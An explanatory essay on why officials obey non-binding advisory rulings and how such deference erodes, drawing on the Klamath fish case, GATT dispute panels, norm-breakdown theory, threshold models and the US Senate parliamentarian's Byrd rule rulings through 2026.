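# Why non-binding rulings are obeyed, and when they stop being obeyed

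## What an advisory ruling is, and six reasons to follow one

An advisory ruling is an advisory body's formal answer to a question within its remit. The body may be a person or a panel, and the decision-maker who receives the ruling may lawfully reject it. Legislatures take such rulings on procedure, hospitals on research ethics, drug regulators on new medicines, and AI companies on whether a model is safe enough to release. Decision-makers usually follow the advice, sometimes when they would have chosen differently on their own. Deference means following advice because of who gave it, and an override is an open decision against the advice.

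An advisory ruling has no more legal force than ordinary expert advice, but it comes from a body with a recognised role, addresses a defined question, and is usually specific enough for other people to tell whether the decision-maker followed it. By contrast, a company that pays an engineer for an opinion can ignore the report, and probably no outsider will ever know. A court order is binding. Anyone who disobeys one commits a fresh wrong, whatever the merits of the original dispute, and a judge can fine or jail them for it. A veto does not depend on obedience, because the blocked act has no legal force until the veto's holder consents or some special procedure overcomes it.

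### How binding "advisory" can be

A dispute about two species of fish shows how broadly the word "advisory" can be used. In 1992 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams and canals of the Klamath Irrigation Project in Oregon and California, notified the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect the endangered Lost River and shortnose suckers. The Service replied with a biological opinion, the written assessment that the Endangered Species Act requires. It concluded that running the project long term would probably jeopardise the fish, and that the Bureau could avoid this by, among other things, keeping minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts who stood to lose water then sued the Service. The government answered that the opinion was only advice, so any harm came from the Bureau's decision, not from the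 Service.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the government in *Bennett et al. v. Spear et al.* (1997). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Service's opinion had a "powerful coercive effect" whatever its status in theory. The Bureau could reject the opinion, but it would have had to record its reasons, and finding good ones would ordinarily have required research on species and habitats outside its expertise. If those reasons proved wrong, individuals could be punished, because anyone who knowingly "took" a protected animal, which includes seriously damaging its habitat, faced civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, or criminal fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison. An agency that kept to the Service's conditions was safe from these penalties. The government's brief conceded that agencies very rarely proceed with an action the Service has found likely to jeopardise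 a species.

The Court contrasted this with an earlier case about closing military bases, in which a commission and the Secretary of Defense had sent the President recommendations that were in no way binding. Both documents were advisory, but the President could reject the recommendations without penalty, while rejecting the document in the later case could lead to a prison sentence.

The voting rule matters too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade from 1948 to 1995, panels heard complaints between governments. A panel's report took effect only if member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it alone. *GATT disputes*, compiled by the World Trade Organization (WTO) secretariat for the treaty's seventieth anniversary in 2018, lists 136 reports. Governments adopted 96 of them, or about 71 percent.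 The losing side blocked 28, and the remaining 12 lapsed for other reasons, mostly because nobody put them up for adoption. After the WTO succeeded GATT, a report that nobody appealed took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

The binding force of advice depends on who may reject it, how many of them must agree, and what consequences they face for rejecting it. Many advisory bodies work under an intermediate arrangement called "comply or explain", in which the decision-maker must either follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

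### The six reasons

The simplest reason to follow advice is that the adviser is probably right. A water agency that overruled the government's fish biologists about suckers would be relying on its own amateur judgment. This reason weakens when the decision-maker has good information of its own or suspects that the adviser has an agenda.

People also defer to an adviser they regard as legitimate, meaning that it has a rightful claim to be heard and has reached its answer fairly, even if they think the answer is wrong. An ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints against public offices and can recommend a remedy but not order one, depends largely on such legitimacy. *Justice without force* (2026), an article from Malta that the European Ombudsman republished, attributes the office's influence to its credibility, the quality of its reasoning and the fairness of its procedures. The article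 is sympathetic to the office and gives no compliance figures, but it acknowledges that political pressure sometimes leads officials to ignore recommendations.

Rivals who take turns at being the weaker party have a further reason to follow a ruling, because each wants a neutral referee it can trust when its turn comes. The United States was the complainant in 34 of the adopted GATT reports and the respondent in 27. If it had wrecked the panels to escape one defeat, it would have lost the use of them for its own complaints. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, built a formal model of why politicians put up with independent courts. In the model, they keep doing so only if political competition is real, the court's doctrine is moderate, and the parties are risk-averse and care about the future. A preliminary empirical test supported the model. Stephenson studied courts that can strike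 down laws, but the logic should apply with more force to a referee who can only advise, since the parties can ignore the advice without first changing any law.

GATT also shows this motive weakening. Governments adopted every report issued in the early 1960s and the early 1970s, but only 11 of 27 between 1990 and 1995. *"Majors" Endangering GATT Dispute Settlement System* (Raghavan, 1991) reported from Geneva that the four largest traders (the United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada) had not implemented, or had only partly implemented, rulings against them. They said they would act once the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations was over. This may be partly because governments had less reason to protect a dispute system they were already renegotiating, although governments holding back concessions as bargaining chips would have behaved in the same way.

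Officials also follow advisory rulings to shift blame, using an adviser's ruling as cover for a decision they wanted anyway. A Senate leader who privately dislikes a measure that the party's supporters demand can let the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's adviser on procedure, rule it out. *Interpose Your Friendly Hand* (Whittington 2005) makes the related argument that elected officials who cannot get their agenda past some obstruction may welcome a sympathetic US Supreme Court that clears the way. Such compliance is sincere enough, but an observer can learn very little from it about what the same official would do with an unwelcome ruling.

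In the Klamath case, the reason for following the advice was fear of a legal backstop, meaning a law, regulator or court that can punish the decision-maker for what the advice warned against. The adviser cannot punish anyone, but ignoring the warning makes a later defence harder because the decision-maker cannot claim not to have known.

The last reason is that some advisers issue only rulings they expect the decision-maker to obey. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall declared that President Thomas Jefferson's administration had wrongly withheld an official's commission, but held that the Supreme Court had no power to order its delivery, so Jefferson had no order to disobey. *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* applies game theory to that conflict and treats Jefferson's preferences about judicial review as one of the factors that shaped it.

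These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions in Court*, a study of unwritten constitutional rules, separates a "thin" sense of obligation, which rests on a credible threat of sanctions, from a "thick" one, which rests on a sincere belief that political morality requires compliance. The sanctions may be non-legal, such as public disgrace, retaliation or non-cooperation by the other party, and defeat at the next election. An official moved only by fear of them can easily claim to act on principle. Vermeule adds that some officials must be sincere, because otherwise the others would have no reason to imitate them.

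### A simple model

Most of this fits into one inequality. It is a home-made reduction of the reasoning that political scientists apply to repeated games, in which the same parties meet again and can respond to what happened last time. It is an aid to thinking, and nobody should mistake it for an estimated model. A decision-maker follows the advice when

G ≤ pS + R + dV

G is the gain the decision-maker expects from overriding the advice instead of following it. S is the size of the possible punishment and p is its probability, so pS is the expected punishment, which represents the legal backstop. R is the immediate loss of reputation. V is the future value of having a referee whom all sides trust, assuming an override would destroy that value, and d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the decision-maker puts on the future.

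The adviser's expertise lowers G. Suppose a decision-maker gains 20 by overriding the adviser when the adviser is wrong and loses 30 when the adviser is right. If the decision-maker thinks the adviser has a 30 percent chance of being right, the expected gain from overriding is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, which is 5. At a 50 percent chance it is −5, so the decision-maker has no reason to override even without the other terms. Blame shifting also lowers G, because a decision-maker who overrides the adviser can no longer blame the adviser for a bad outcome. Legitimacy mostly appears as R, the penalty for defying a body that other people respect.

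Suppose a governing party's procedural adviser has ruled a favourite measure out of order. In arbitrary units, passing the measure anyway is worth 10. Doing so carries a 20 percent chance of a punishment of size 15, which is an expected loss of 3, and a loss of reputation of 2. The trusted referee is worth 10 in the long run, and the party leader gives the future a weight, d, of 0.9, which makes 9. The right-hand side comes to 14, more than the 10 gained by passing the measure, so the leader follows the advice. Then the leader decides to retire after the session, and d falls to 0.4. The last term shrinks to 4 and the total to 9, so the override becomes worthwhile, even though the adviser, the ruling and the law haven't changed. With these numbers, the decision flips when d drops below 0.5.

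The fall would be steeper in a model that counts every future period. If the referee yields a benefit v in each one, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before it, the whole future is worth vδ/(1 − δ). That is 19 times v at δ = 0.95, but only v at δ = 0.5. A leader who becomes moderately more impatient can therefore lose most of the reason for restraint.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, modelled this problem for trade treaties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a while. To deter cheating, the punishment must take away at least as much as the cheat gained. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than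 they raise the treaty's benefits, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Similarly, there is a limit to how much a decision-maker will give up to follow an adviser's ruling, and goodwill alone does not raise that limit.

There are good objections to treating deference as a calculation. *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter on social norms, argues that people often follow a norm automatically because the situation resembles others in which they followed it, provided they expect enough other people to follow it too. They are more likely to deliberate when they have to answer for the choice, when the consequences are large and lasting, or when they feel tempted to shirk. If that is right, the inequality describes high-stakes cases fairly well and routine ones badly, and a long, uneventful record of obedience may come from officials who have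 never weighed the choice. *A Theory of Constitutional Norms* objects that game-theoretic accounts are too narrow, because constitutional norms turn abstract values into concrete practices, much as etiquette does with politeness. On that view, an official may follow a practice because it is part of what fair government means. One could add such a conviction to the inequality as another reason not to override, but then the inequality would fit any behaviour and no longer explain much.

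### Why a high compliance rate proves little

If the adviser can also do this calculation, the compliance rate can hide a loss of influence. Suppose that in one year the adviser would rule against the decision-maker on the merits in ten cases, and that the gains from overriding are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20. The decision-maker would obey seven of the ten rulings if the right-hand side were 14, but only four if it were 9. A candid adviser would issue all ten, so the compliance rate would fall from 70 to 40 percent and everyone would see the change. A cautious adviser would issue only the rulings that would be obeyed, seven in the first case and four in the second, and would have a compliance rate of 100 percent both times despite losing nearly half of their influence.

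A group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that ask for modest changes. They compare these scholars to a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than a rival district's, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

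Downs and colleagues' remedy is to measure the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The equivalent for an advisory body is how far the decision-maker departed from what it would have done without the advice. Nobody can observe that directly, and Downs and colleagues call their own measures for treaties crude. Still, one ruling that led the decision-maker to give up something it badly wanted is better evidence of power than fifty that required no sacrifice.

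Decision-makers select cases as well. They can bypass an adviser by not asking, by asking a different question, or by using another procedure, and these bypasses don't show up in the compliance rate. *The Rules We Live By* gives an example from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving community of hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. Nobody broke the rule that help must be repaid, because they avoided situations where it would apply.

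The opposite error is also possible. In *Adjudication without Enforcement in GATT Disputes*, Reinhardt (2001) found that governments accused of breaking trade rules conceded more before a panel ruled than afterwards, although GATT had no power to enforce anything. Reinhardt argues that the complaining government bargains harder while it believes a ruling might make the other side concede, and so gets a better settlement even from an opponent that privately intends to ignore the ruling. This effect ends once the panel rules. A count of compliance that began with the ruling would miss these early concessions and would probably cover mostly disputes in which the parties had been least willing to give way.

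## How unwritten rules of deference break down

Officials who follow an adviser's rulings year after year, though no law requires it, are observing an unwritten rule, which social scientists call a norm. Most people conform to a norm, partly because most expect disapproval if they don't. Scholars have mostly studied how norms fail among presidents and legislators, but much of what they found also applies to deference.

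### Open breach and quiet revision

*How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) distinguishes norms that politicians destroy from norms that they "decompose". Politicians destroy a norm by openly breaking it. American presidents had kept to two terms since George Washington, until Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third in 1940, won, and later won a fourth. In decomposition, officials reinterpret the norm a little at a time, claiming at every step to be complying, until it no longer constrains them much.

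Chafetz and Pozen give the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) as an example of decomposition. OLC, part of the US Justice Department, writes legal opinions for the executive branch, and officials used to treat those opinions as final. Drawing on research by the legal scholar Daphna Renan, they describe how the White House and the agencies came to settle more and more questions in informal working groups instead, though nobody ever decided to drop the old practice. "Always consult OLC" can soften into "consult OLC when feasible", and then into "seek advice from some legal office", and at each stage an official can truthfully claim to have taken legal advice.

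Most real cases fall between these extremes. Even before Roosevelt ran, politicians argued about whether the two-term rule covered partial or nonconsecutive terms. Law can also replace a norm, which Chafetz and Pozen call displacement. Roosevelt's breach led to the Twenty-Second Amendment, which since 1951 has barred anyone from winning the presidency more than twice.

A norm can loosen in what it requires, whom it covers, or when it allows exceptions. Senators of both parties kept condemning "excessive" use of the filibuster, a tactic for blocking votes, while using it so routinely that the word lost most of its meaning. The norm that the White House must not interfere in criminal investigations shrinks if fewer officials count as "the White House". President Barack Obama justified some unusually bold uses of executive power by citing unprecedented obstruction in Congress. A decision-maker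 facing an unwelcome advisory ruling can do the same by reading it narrowly, claiming that a new department never had to ask for one, or pleading an emergency.

Chafetz and Pozen argue that quiet reinterpretation is often a greater danger to a good norm than open violation. When an official openly breaks a norm, opponents demand a justification, journalists and voters react, and courts or legislatures may step in. If the official only reinterprets it, critics must first persuade people that anything has changed, usually with no authority to settle the point. Chafetz and Pozen thought in 2018 that respect for the Senate parliamentarian was among the norms eroding in this way.

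They qualify the argument in several ways. Open defiance can succeed if it happens often enough, and it may encourage quiet revision elsewhere. Open breaches would also become more dangerous if critics accepted the argument and stopped resisting them. The argument depends, too, on working elections, a strong press and power spread across several institutions. Their main evidence was the resistance to President Donald Trump during his first year and a half in office, which they thought might leave many of the norms he attacked stronger. They added that his re-election could upend some of those norms, and he did win again in 2024. The theory may still be right, but that early resistance is weak evidence for it.

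### Intent, rejection and doubt

Postema (2022), in *Constitutional Norms*, sorts norm-breakers by their aims. Infringers depart from a norm without meaning to challenge it. Entrepreneurs challenge it to reform or replace it, while saboteurs want to destroy it or the constitutional system it belongs to. The harm a breach does depends on how seriously the other participants take their own responsibility for the practice.

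Postema is most concerned with sabotage, while Chafetz and Pozen are most concerned with quiet revision. These concerns overlap because a saboteur can work quietly. Postema notes that aspiring authoritarians often preserve the outward forms of a constitution while hollowing out its content. But intent is hard to establish. A hospital manager who skips the ethics board may be in a hurry, want a better board, or want no board at all, and the record will look the same in each case. An outsider can more easily check whether the manager admitted to departing from the rule.

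In *The drunken dinner guest of democratic politics*, Kappé and Uzman (2025) think the worst damage comes from people who openly reject unwritten rules from outside the practice. The Czech president Miloš Zeman called constitutional conventions "totally idiotic", arguing that truly constitutional rules would be in the constitution. A politician who makes excuses for breaking a convention at least admits that the breach needs excusing. Zeman's objection applies to every convention at once, and conventions generally have no independent body to enforce them. However, Kappé and Uzman reason from concepts and examples, and do not compare how norms fared after open and quiet breaches.

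Another account starts from "institutional forbearance", which the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt defined as avoiding acts that respect the letter of the law but obviously violate its spirit. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that this definition is too broad. If every US senator voted to abolish the filibuster, they might violate the spirit of a chamber designed to restrain majorities, but we would have no reason to expect democracy to suffer. Ingham redefines forbearance as refraining from acts that are legitimate but that people do not generally recognise as such.

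The argument treats compliance with democratic rules as a self-enforcing equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. Leaders obey the rules because they expect mass resistance if they don't, and each citizen will join that resistance only if enough others seem likely to join. If a leader does something of doubtful legitimacy, some citizens protest and others accept it. All of them may be sincere, but each side suspects the other of putting party before principle. Everyone then lowers their estimate of how many people would defend the rules, and fewer are willing to resist next time. In this account, forbearance protects the shared expectations on which compliance depends.

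Ingham's example is the Senate Republicans' refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. Democrats had stalled many of President George W. Bush's judicial nominees, so one could argue that no norm of prompt hearings was left for the Republicans to break. Ingham's argument doesn't depend on whether the norm had survived, because the refusal did harm simply by being so open to dispute.

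Chafetz and Pozen worry that ambiguous acts provoke too little reaction, while Ingham worries that people will react to them and split over whether anyone broke the rule. If obedience to an adviser declines after a change that nobody noticed or disputed, that supports Chafetz and Pozen, because Ingham's mechanism requires a reaction. A decline that follows a bitter argument about whether anyone broke the rule fits Ingham better.

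Ingham's argument also suggests that advisers can be useful for reasons that have little to do with expertise. Most citizens don't know the rules, but they can infer that an act was legitimate if the people who would normally object stay silent. A trusted adviser could give everyone the same signal at once by publishing a clear ruling.

A loss of deference does not always harm the public, because an adviser may be wrong or may be defending a bad rule. Chafetz and Pozen point out that norms have helped to entrench white supremacy and other injustices. Kappé and Uzman discuss the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's idea of "constitutional hardball", which means lawful tactics that break with assumptions everyone had taken for granted. Tushnet thinks that hardball sometimes brings desirable change.

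### Four ways round an adviser

A decision-maker who dislikes a ruling, or expects to, can openly override it or bypass the adviser. The White House bypassed the Office of Legal Counsel by taking legal questions to working groups instead, and Senate Republicans used floor votes to bypass the parliamentarian in 2025.

Replacement means dismissing or re-staffing the advisory body so that the advice changes. In 2001 Senate Republicans dismissed a parliamentarian they had picked, after a ruling they disliked. *Shaping Institutions* (Fuchs and Fukuda, 2024) describes a corporate version, in which a chief executive gradually fills the board with "yes-men". A remit change alters what the body may rule on or the standard it applies. The same paper includes a rough parallel from Nicaragua, where President Daniel Ortega had the constitutional term limits removed in 2014, so he no longer had any to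 defy.

The quieter routes usually bring smaller losses because they can reduce all three terms on the right side of G ≤ pS + R + dV. Take the party leader who stood to gain 10 from an override but lose 14, and suppose the leader doesn't ask the adviser. With no written warning on file, a prosecutor or opponent has less to use, so the expected punishment might fall from 3 to 1. Few people notice, so the reputational loss might fall from 2 to 1. The adviser keeps most of their standing and remains available for the next dispute, so the loss from damaging a trusted referee might fall from 9 to 3. The total is now 5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the leader goes ahead. These figures are invented, but all three reductions are plausible.

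Replacing an adviser is harder to hide, but the leader can blame the budget or a reorganisation. It may also be worth the trouble over many cases, because the new adviser knows why the old one left. A change to the adviser's remit can look like routine administration, and afterwards the leader may well follow every ruling the adviser makes.

A leader who avoids an unwelcome ruling by not asking for one gets no expert opinion and has nobody else to blame if things go wrong. Not asking also attracts attention when everybody expects the question. If a drug regulator has always convened its committee before approving a certain kind of medicine, people will notice when it approves one without a meeting.

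### How one breach becomes general

Many advisers serve several decision-makers, at once or in succession, and each decision-maker watches what the others get away with. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models how such choices add up. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the costs for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Officials who defy an adviser are in a similar position, because critics will find it harder to single out the tenth offender than the first.

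Suppose ten committee chairs answer to the same procedural adviser, and each has a threshold, which is the number of other chairs who must defy the adviser before that chair will too. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The chair with a threshold of 0 defies the adviser regardless of what the others do, but the other nine keep obeying because each needs to see at least two breaches first.

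If one of the 2s drops to 1, perhaps because that chair has a bill that matters slightly more this year, the average threshold falls only from 4.6 to 4.5, but all ten chairs end up defying the adviser. The first breach brings in the chair with a threshold of 1, the second brings in the chair with a threshold of 2, and so on through the rest.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a breach to spread to all N members of a group: at every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. The original ten chairs fail this test at L = 1, because only one of them has a threshold of 1 or lower. A group in which everyone has a threshold of 1 fails it at L = 0, because nobody will defy the adviser first, even though every member would do so after one other had.

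An outside observer would probably describe the first ten chairs as nine loyal officials and a rogue, and the second ten as a group that had lost all respect for the rules, even though the two groups differ in only one member. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does. Kuran (1989) adds that people may hide what they want. A regime that many privately hate can look unshakeable because nobody wants to lead the opposition, and then collapse after a minor shock. *Now out of Never* applies this argument to the East European revolutions of 1989. If officials similarly hide their resentment of an adviser, decades of unbroken obedience are a poor guide to whether the next breach will set off a general one.

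The model leaves out some things that matter for advisers. Its thresholds are fixed, so it can't account for the backlash that Chafetz and Pozen describe, in which punishing the first offender makes everyone else more cautious. In the model, everyone also sees every breach. A bypass that only two people know about can't push the other eight over their thresholds, so quiet bypasses may spread more slowly than open ones, even though they are easier. Gossip among insiders would speed that spread.

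Chance also matters. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members occasionally acted against their thresholds. They found that this randomness made large groups more predictable, because a few accidental breaches could carry the process across a gap between thresholds. Groups of ten remained erratic, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points in the share of members who joined in, compared with 27 without the randomness. Most advisers answer to small groups, so the moment of collapse is unlikely to be predictable.

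The evidence for the model is also limited. Granovetter's article contained no empirical test. Pollock's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* summarises a later experiment in which a committed minority of about a quarter overturned a group's convention, though critics dispute how far the result applies outside the laboratory.

### Nine candidate predictors

These theories and the inequality suggest nine conditions that might predict whether a decision-maker follows advice. Each could turn out to be wrong.

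| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stakes | The more a decision-maker would gain by ignoring advice, the more likely they are to escape it | Decision-makers accept costly rulings as readily as cheap ones |
| Expected reversal of roles | Those who expect to need the adviser's protection later obey more | Parties or firms with no prospect of changing places obey just as much |
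| Visibility of the advice | Decision-makers override published advice less often than confidential advice | Publication makes no difference to overrides |
| Clarity of the rule | Clear rules produce obedience or open breach; vague ones produce reinterpretation | Officials reinterpret clear rules just as easily |
| An available workaround | Where a lawful detour exists, decision-makers bypass the adviser instead of overriding | They override openly although an easy detour is available |
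| Who can dismiss the advisers | Advisers whom the decision-maker can dismiss give softer advice, or lose their posts after unwelcome rulings | Such advisers repeatedly issue costly rulings and stay |
| A legal backstop | Obedience is higher where ignoring a warning can bring punishment | Obedience stays the same after the penalty disappears |
| Earlier breaches | Each unpunished breach makes another more likely | Obedience recovers although nobody punished the breach or changed the rules |
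| Competition from rivals | Decision-makers who expect rivals to ignore similar advice ignore it first | They keep following advice after their rivals have stopped |

*The Weight of Precedent* (Goldstein and Schumock, 2024) derives several of these in a formal model of a leader and the leader's party. Each gets x per period from cooperating while a norm lasts, and 1 per period once it is gone. A leader whose party will not punish a breach breaks the norm if the one-off gain is at least (x − 1)/(1 − δ), where δ is again the discount factor. If x is 1.5, a patient leader with a δ of 0.9 needs a gain of at least 5, while a leader with a δ of 0.5 needs a gain of at least 1.

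Parties outlast leaders, so they have reason to be more patient and may want to restrain a leader who is tempted to stop deferring. To do so, a party must withhold cooperation for a while, which also hurts the party. If the threatened punishment is too long, the party would not want to carry it out, so the leader has little reason to believe the threat.

When Goldstein and Schumock add a second party, competition can either weaken or strengthen the norm. A governing party that expects its rival to tolerate a norm-breaking leader has more reason to break the norm first and benefit from doing so. But if it expects the rival to respect the norm, it can discipline its own leader more credibly. Little can therefore be predicted from competition without some evidence of what each side expects of the other. These expectations also matter when the parties may trade places, since a referee is worth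 preserving only if the other side will listen to it too.

The prediction about earlier breaches draws on Fuchs and Fukuda. In their model, each abuse of a position weakens the norm and makes the next abuse more rewarding, while each act of respect strengthens the norm. Once the norm falls below a certain strength, it keeps weakening. Two institutions with identical written rules can end up with very different norms because of how their first few leaders behaved. But in the model a breach can also lead to a stronger written rule, as Roosevelt's did. A flagrant override may lead to new legal powers for the adviser, so the response to a breach may matter more than the number of breaches.

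Another problem with visibility is that publishing advice makes it harder to override, which gives decision-makers a reason not to ask for it. A count of overrides alone could make publication appear to work when disobedience had just taken another form. The cases therefore need to include questions that decision-makers didn't ask and advisers who left early, as well as openly rejected rulings.

The conditions also tend to occur together. A decision with large stakes usually attracts more publicity and more lawyers, so obedience in such a case could have several explanations. A handful of institutions is too small a sample to separate nine causes statistically. The most useful comparisons follow one adviser before and after a single condition changes, such as the repeal of a penalty or the arrival of a rival, while most of the others stay the same.

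## The Senate parliamentarian: advice that is usually followed

The US Senate has had a parliamentarian since 1935. The parliamentarian sits just below the presiding officer, advises that officer on the chamber's rules and precedents, and sends new bills to the right committees, but has no vote. Thompson Coburn's *Senate Parliamentarian* (2026), a law firm's short guide to the office, explains that the majority leader, who heads the larger party, appoints the parliamentarian and can dismiss them, as a Republican leader did in 2001. The Democratic leader Harry Reid chose Elizabeth MacDonough in 2012, and leaders of both parties have kept her on since.

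### The filibuster and its main exception

On most bills, senators can keep debating until 60 of the 100 vote to stop. This rule makes the filibuster possible, so a party with 53 seats (the Republicans' total in 2025 and 2026) can't pass much without help from the other side. Budget reconciliation, which Congress created in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, is the main way around this rule. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution instructing certain committees to draft changes to spending or taxes. The Senate then debates the resulting bill for no more than 20 hours and can pass it by a simple majority. Since the vice president breaks ties, 50 senators can be enough. Before the final vote, senators vote on a series of amendments in a "vote-a-rama" that can last all night.

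Without some limit, a majority would put its whole programme into a reconciliation bill. The Byrd rule, which Senator Robert C. Byrd of West Virginia sponsored in the 1980s, lets any senator object to a provision as "extraneous". According to Democracy Docket's *Why the GOP’s newest plan to pass SAVE America Act is DOA*, a provision is extraneous if it has no effect on the budget or if its effect is merely incidental to a change of policy. A provision is also extraneous if it falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote it, adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, changes Social Security, or worsens the deficit when that committee has missed its budget target.

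Most of these tests are fairly mechanical, but the "merely incidental" test requires somebody to judge whether a provision is mainly about the money or the policy, because almost any law has some effect on spending or revenue.

### From the first draft to the Senate floor

The majority's committees show their drafts to the parliamentarian and to the minority's staff. Staff from both parties then argue over the disputed provisions in a closed session called the "Byrd bath", and the parliamentarian advises on each provision. If the advice is unfavourable, the majority can drop the provision or rewrite it and ask again. Roll Call's *Wrapup* describes Republicans preparing in May 2026 to rewrite the provisions they could and remove the rest.

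MacDonough's office doesn't talk to the press, so the public often learns of a ruling from whichever party won the argument. That makes the advice hard to hide, but the first published account may come from a partisan.

The majority can also leave the provision in and risk a point of order on the floor, which is a senator's formal objection that the provision breaks the rules. The majority can then try to waive the rule, which takes 60 votes. If the rule isn't waived, the presiding officer, usually called the chair, decides whether the objection is valid. The chair is the vice president or, more often, a senator from the majority party, and by custom repeats the parliamentarian's advice.

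Under the 1974 Act, it takes 60 votes to overturn the chair's decision on appeal to the full Senate, whether the chair follows the parliamentarian's advice and rules a provision out or ignores the advice and lets it stay. In a Senate divided 53 to 47, neither party has 60 votes, so the chair's decision stands either way. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* points out that a majority could use this to push through a provision that would ordinarily break the Byrd rule. The majority needs only one willing senator in the chair and 41 who will vote to protect the decision.

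Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, moved to appeal a ruling under the Byrd rule during the June 2025 dispute over the baseline for measuring tax cuts, when Democrats had only 47 votes (Congressional Record, 2025). Outside the Budget Act, a simple majority can usually settle a point of order, which is how Republicans got past MacDonough's advice on California's vehicle-emission waivers that year.

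News reports tend to omit the chair's role. Mascaro (2025), in *Top Senate rulemaker tells GOP that some Medicaid spending cuts*, wrote that if Republican leaders kept a forbidden provision they would need 60 votes to overcome objections. That is true only if the chair sides with the parliamentarian. A united majority can disobey an unfavourable Byrd rule ruling, and no court is likely to punish anyone for it. In the inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV, the expected legal punishment, pS, is therefore close to zero. If the majority has much to gain from disobeying, only reputation and the future value of the referee hold it back.

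### The minimum wage and the provider tax

In early 2021 Democrats had 50 senators and the vice president's casting vote. They wanted to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15 as part of the American Rescue Plan Act, President Joe Biden's $1.9 trillion pandemic relief bill. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, so it clearly had a budgetary effect. MacDonough, the parliamentarian, nevertheless advised that it couldn't stay in the bill. Progressives criticised her, according to Thompson Coburn, and some wanted Vice President Kamala Harris to take the chair and ignore the advice. The White House said that Biden was disappointed but respected the decision, and the Senate's version of the bill left the increase out.

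Senator Bernie Sanders offered the wage increase again as an amendment and asked the Senate to waive the budget rules for it. The motion failed by 42 to 58, with eight members of the Democratic caucus voting against. If those votes were sincere, the party gave up very little by obeying the ruling. An override would have kept the increase in the bill for the moment, but opponents of the increase could then have removed it or defeated the bill.

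The June 2025 ruling involved a measure that mattered more to the party behind it. Republicans were writing President Donald Trump's "big, beautiful bill", which extended $3.8 trillion in tax cuts, and they hoped to offset part of the cost by cutting spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One target was the provider tax. Under this arrangement, a state taxes its hospitals, spends the proceeds on higher Medicaid payments to them, and collects a federal contribution towards those payments. Every state except Alaska used some version of it. The House had voted to freeze these taxes, and the Senate draft would have gone further by cutting the rate some states could charge.

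MacDonough advised that the cut broke the Byrd rule. It was one of six Medicaid provisions she ruled against (The Washington Times, 2025). Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, said the Republican proposals would have taken $250 billion out of the programme. Some Republicans called for a challenge to the advice or for MacDonough's dismissal, but their leaders refused. Majority Leader John Thune said, "We have contingency plans," and Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Budget Committee, said he was working with her office. Senator Kevin Cramer told Mascaro there was no appetite for a challenge: "It's the institutional integrity. Even if I'm convinced 100% she's wrong."

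Cramer's remark is an unusually clear statement of deference for a politician, but his party gave up less than the headlines suggested. Staff were already discussing a later start date to make the provision acceptable, and the law Trump signed in July contained a revised cut, beginning in 2028 instead of 2027. On the provider tax, at least, obedience cost Republicans a year of savings and forced them to redraft in a hurry. Several of them hadn't wanted the Senate's version anyway. Josh Hawley, who feared for rural hospitals, said Trump had told him to go back to the House's milder version, and Thom Tillis also had doubts.

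### Immigration money and a ballroom

In May 2026 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to provide about $72 billion for several years of immigration enforcement. Congress normally provides such money through annual appropriations, which need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats were demanding limits on the immigration agencies in exchange for their votes.

MacDonough gave her first advice on 14 May. *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*, a press statement from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats, lists the provisions she ruled against. Some funded Customs and Border Protection activities outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote the provisions. Another would have let the agency spend money on screening children who arrive without a parent, in a way that the statement says undermined existing legal protections. A third provided an additional $2.5 billion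 for the Department of Homeland Security. All of these provisions would need 60 votes if they stayed in the bill. The statement calls the advice a "win for the rule of law" and adds that it did not judge the policies' merits.

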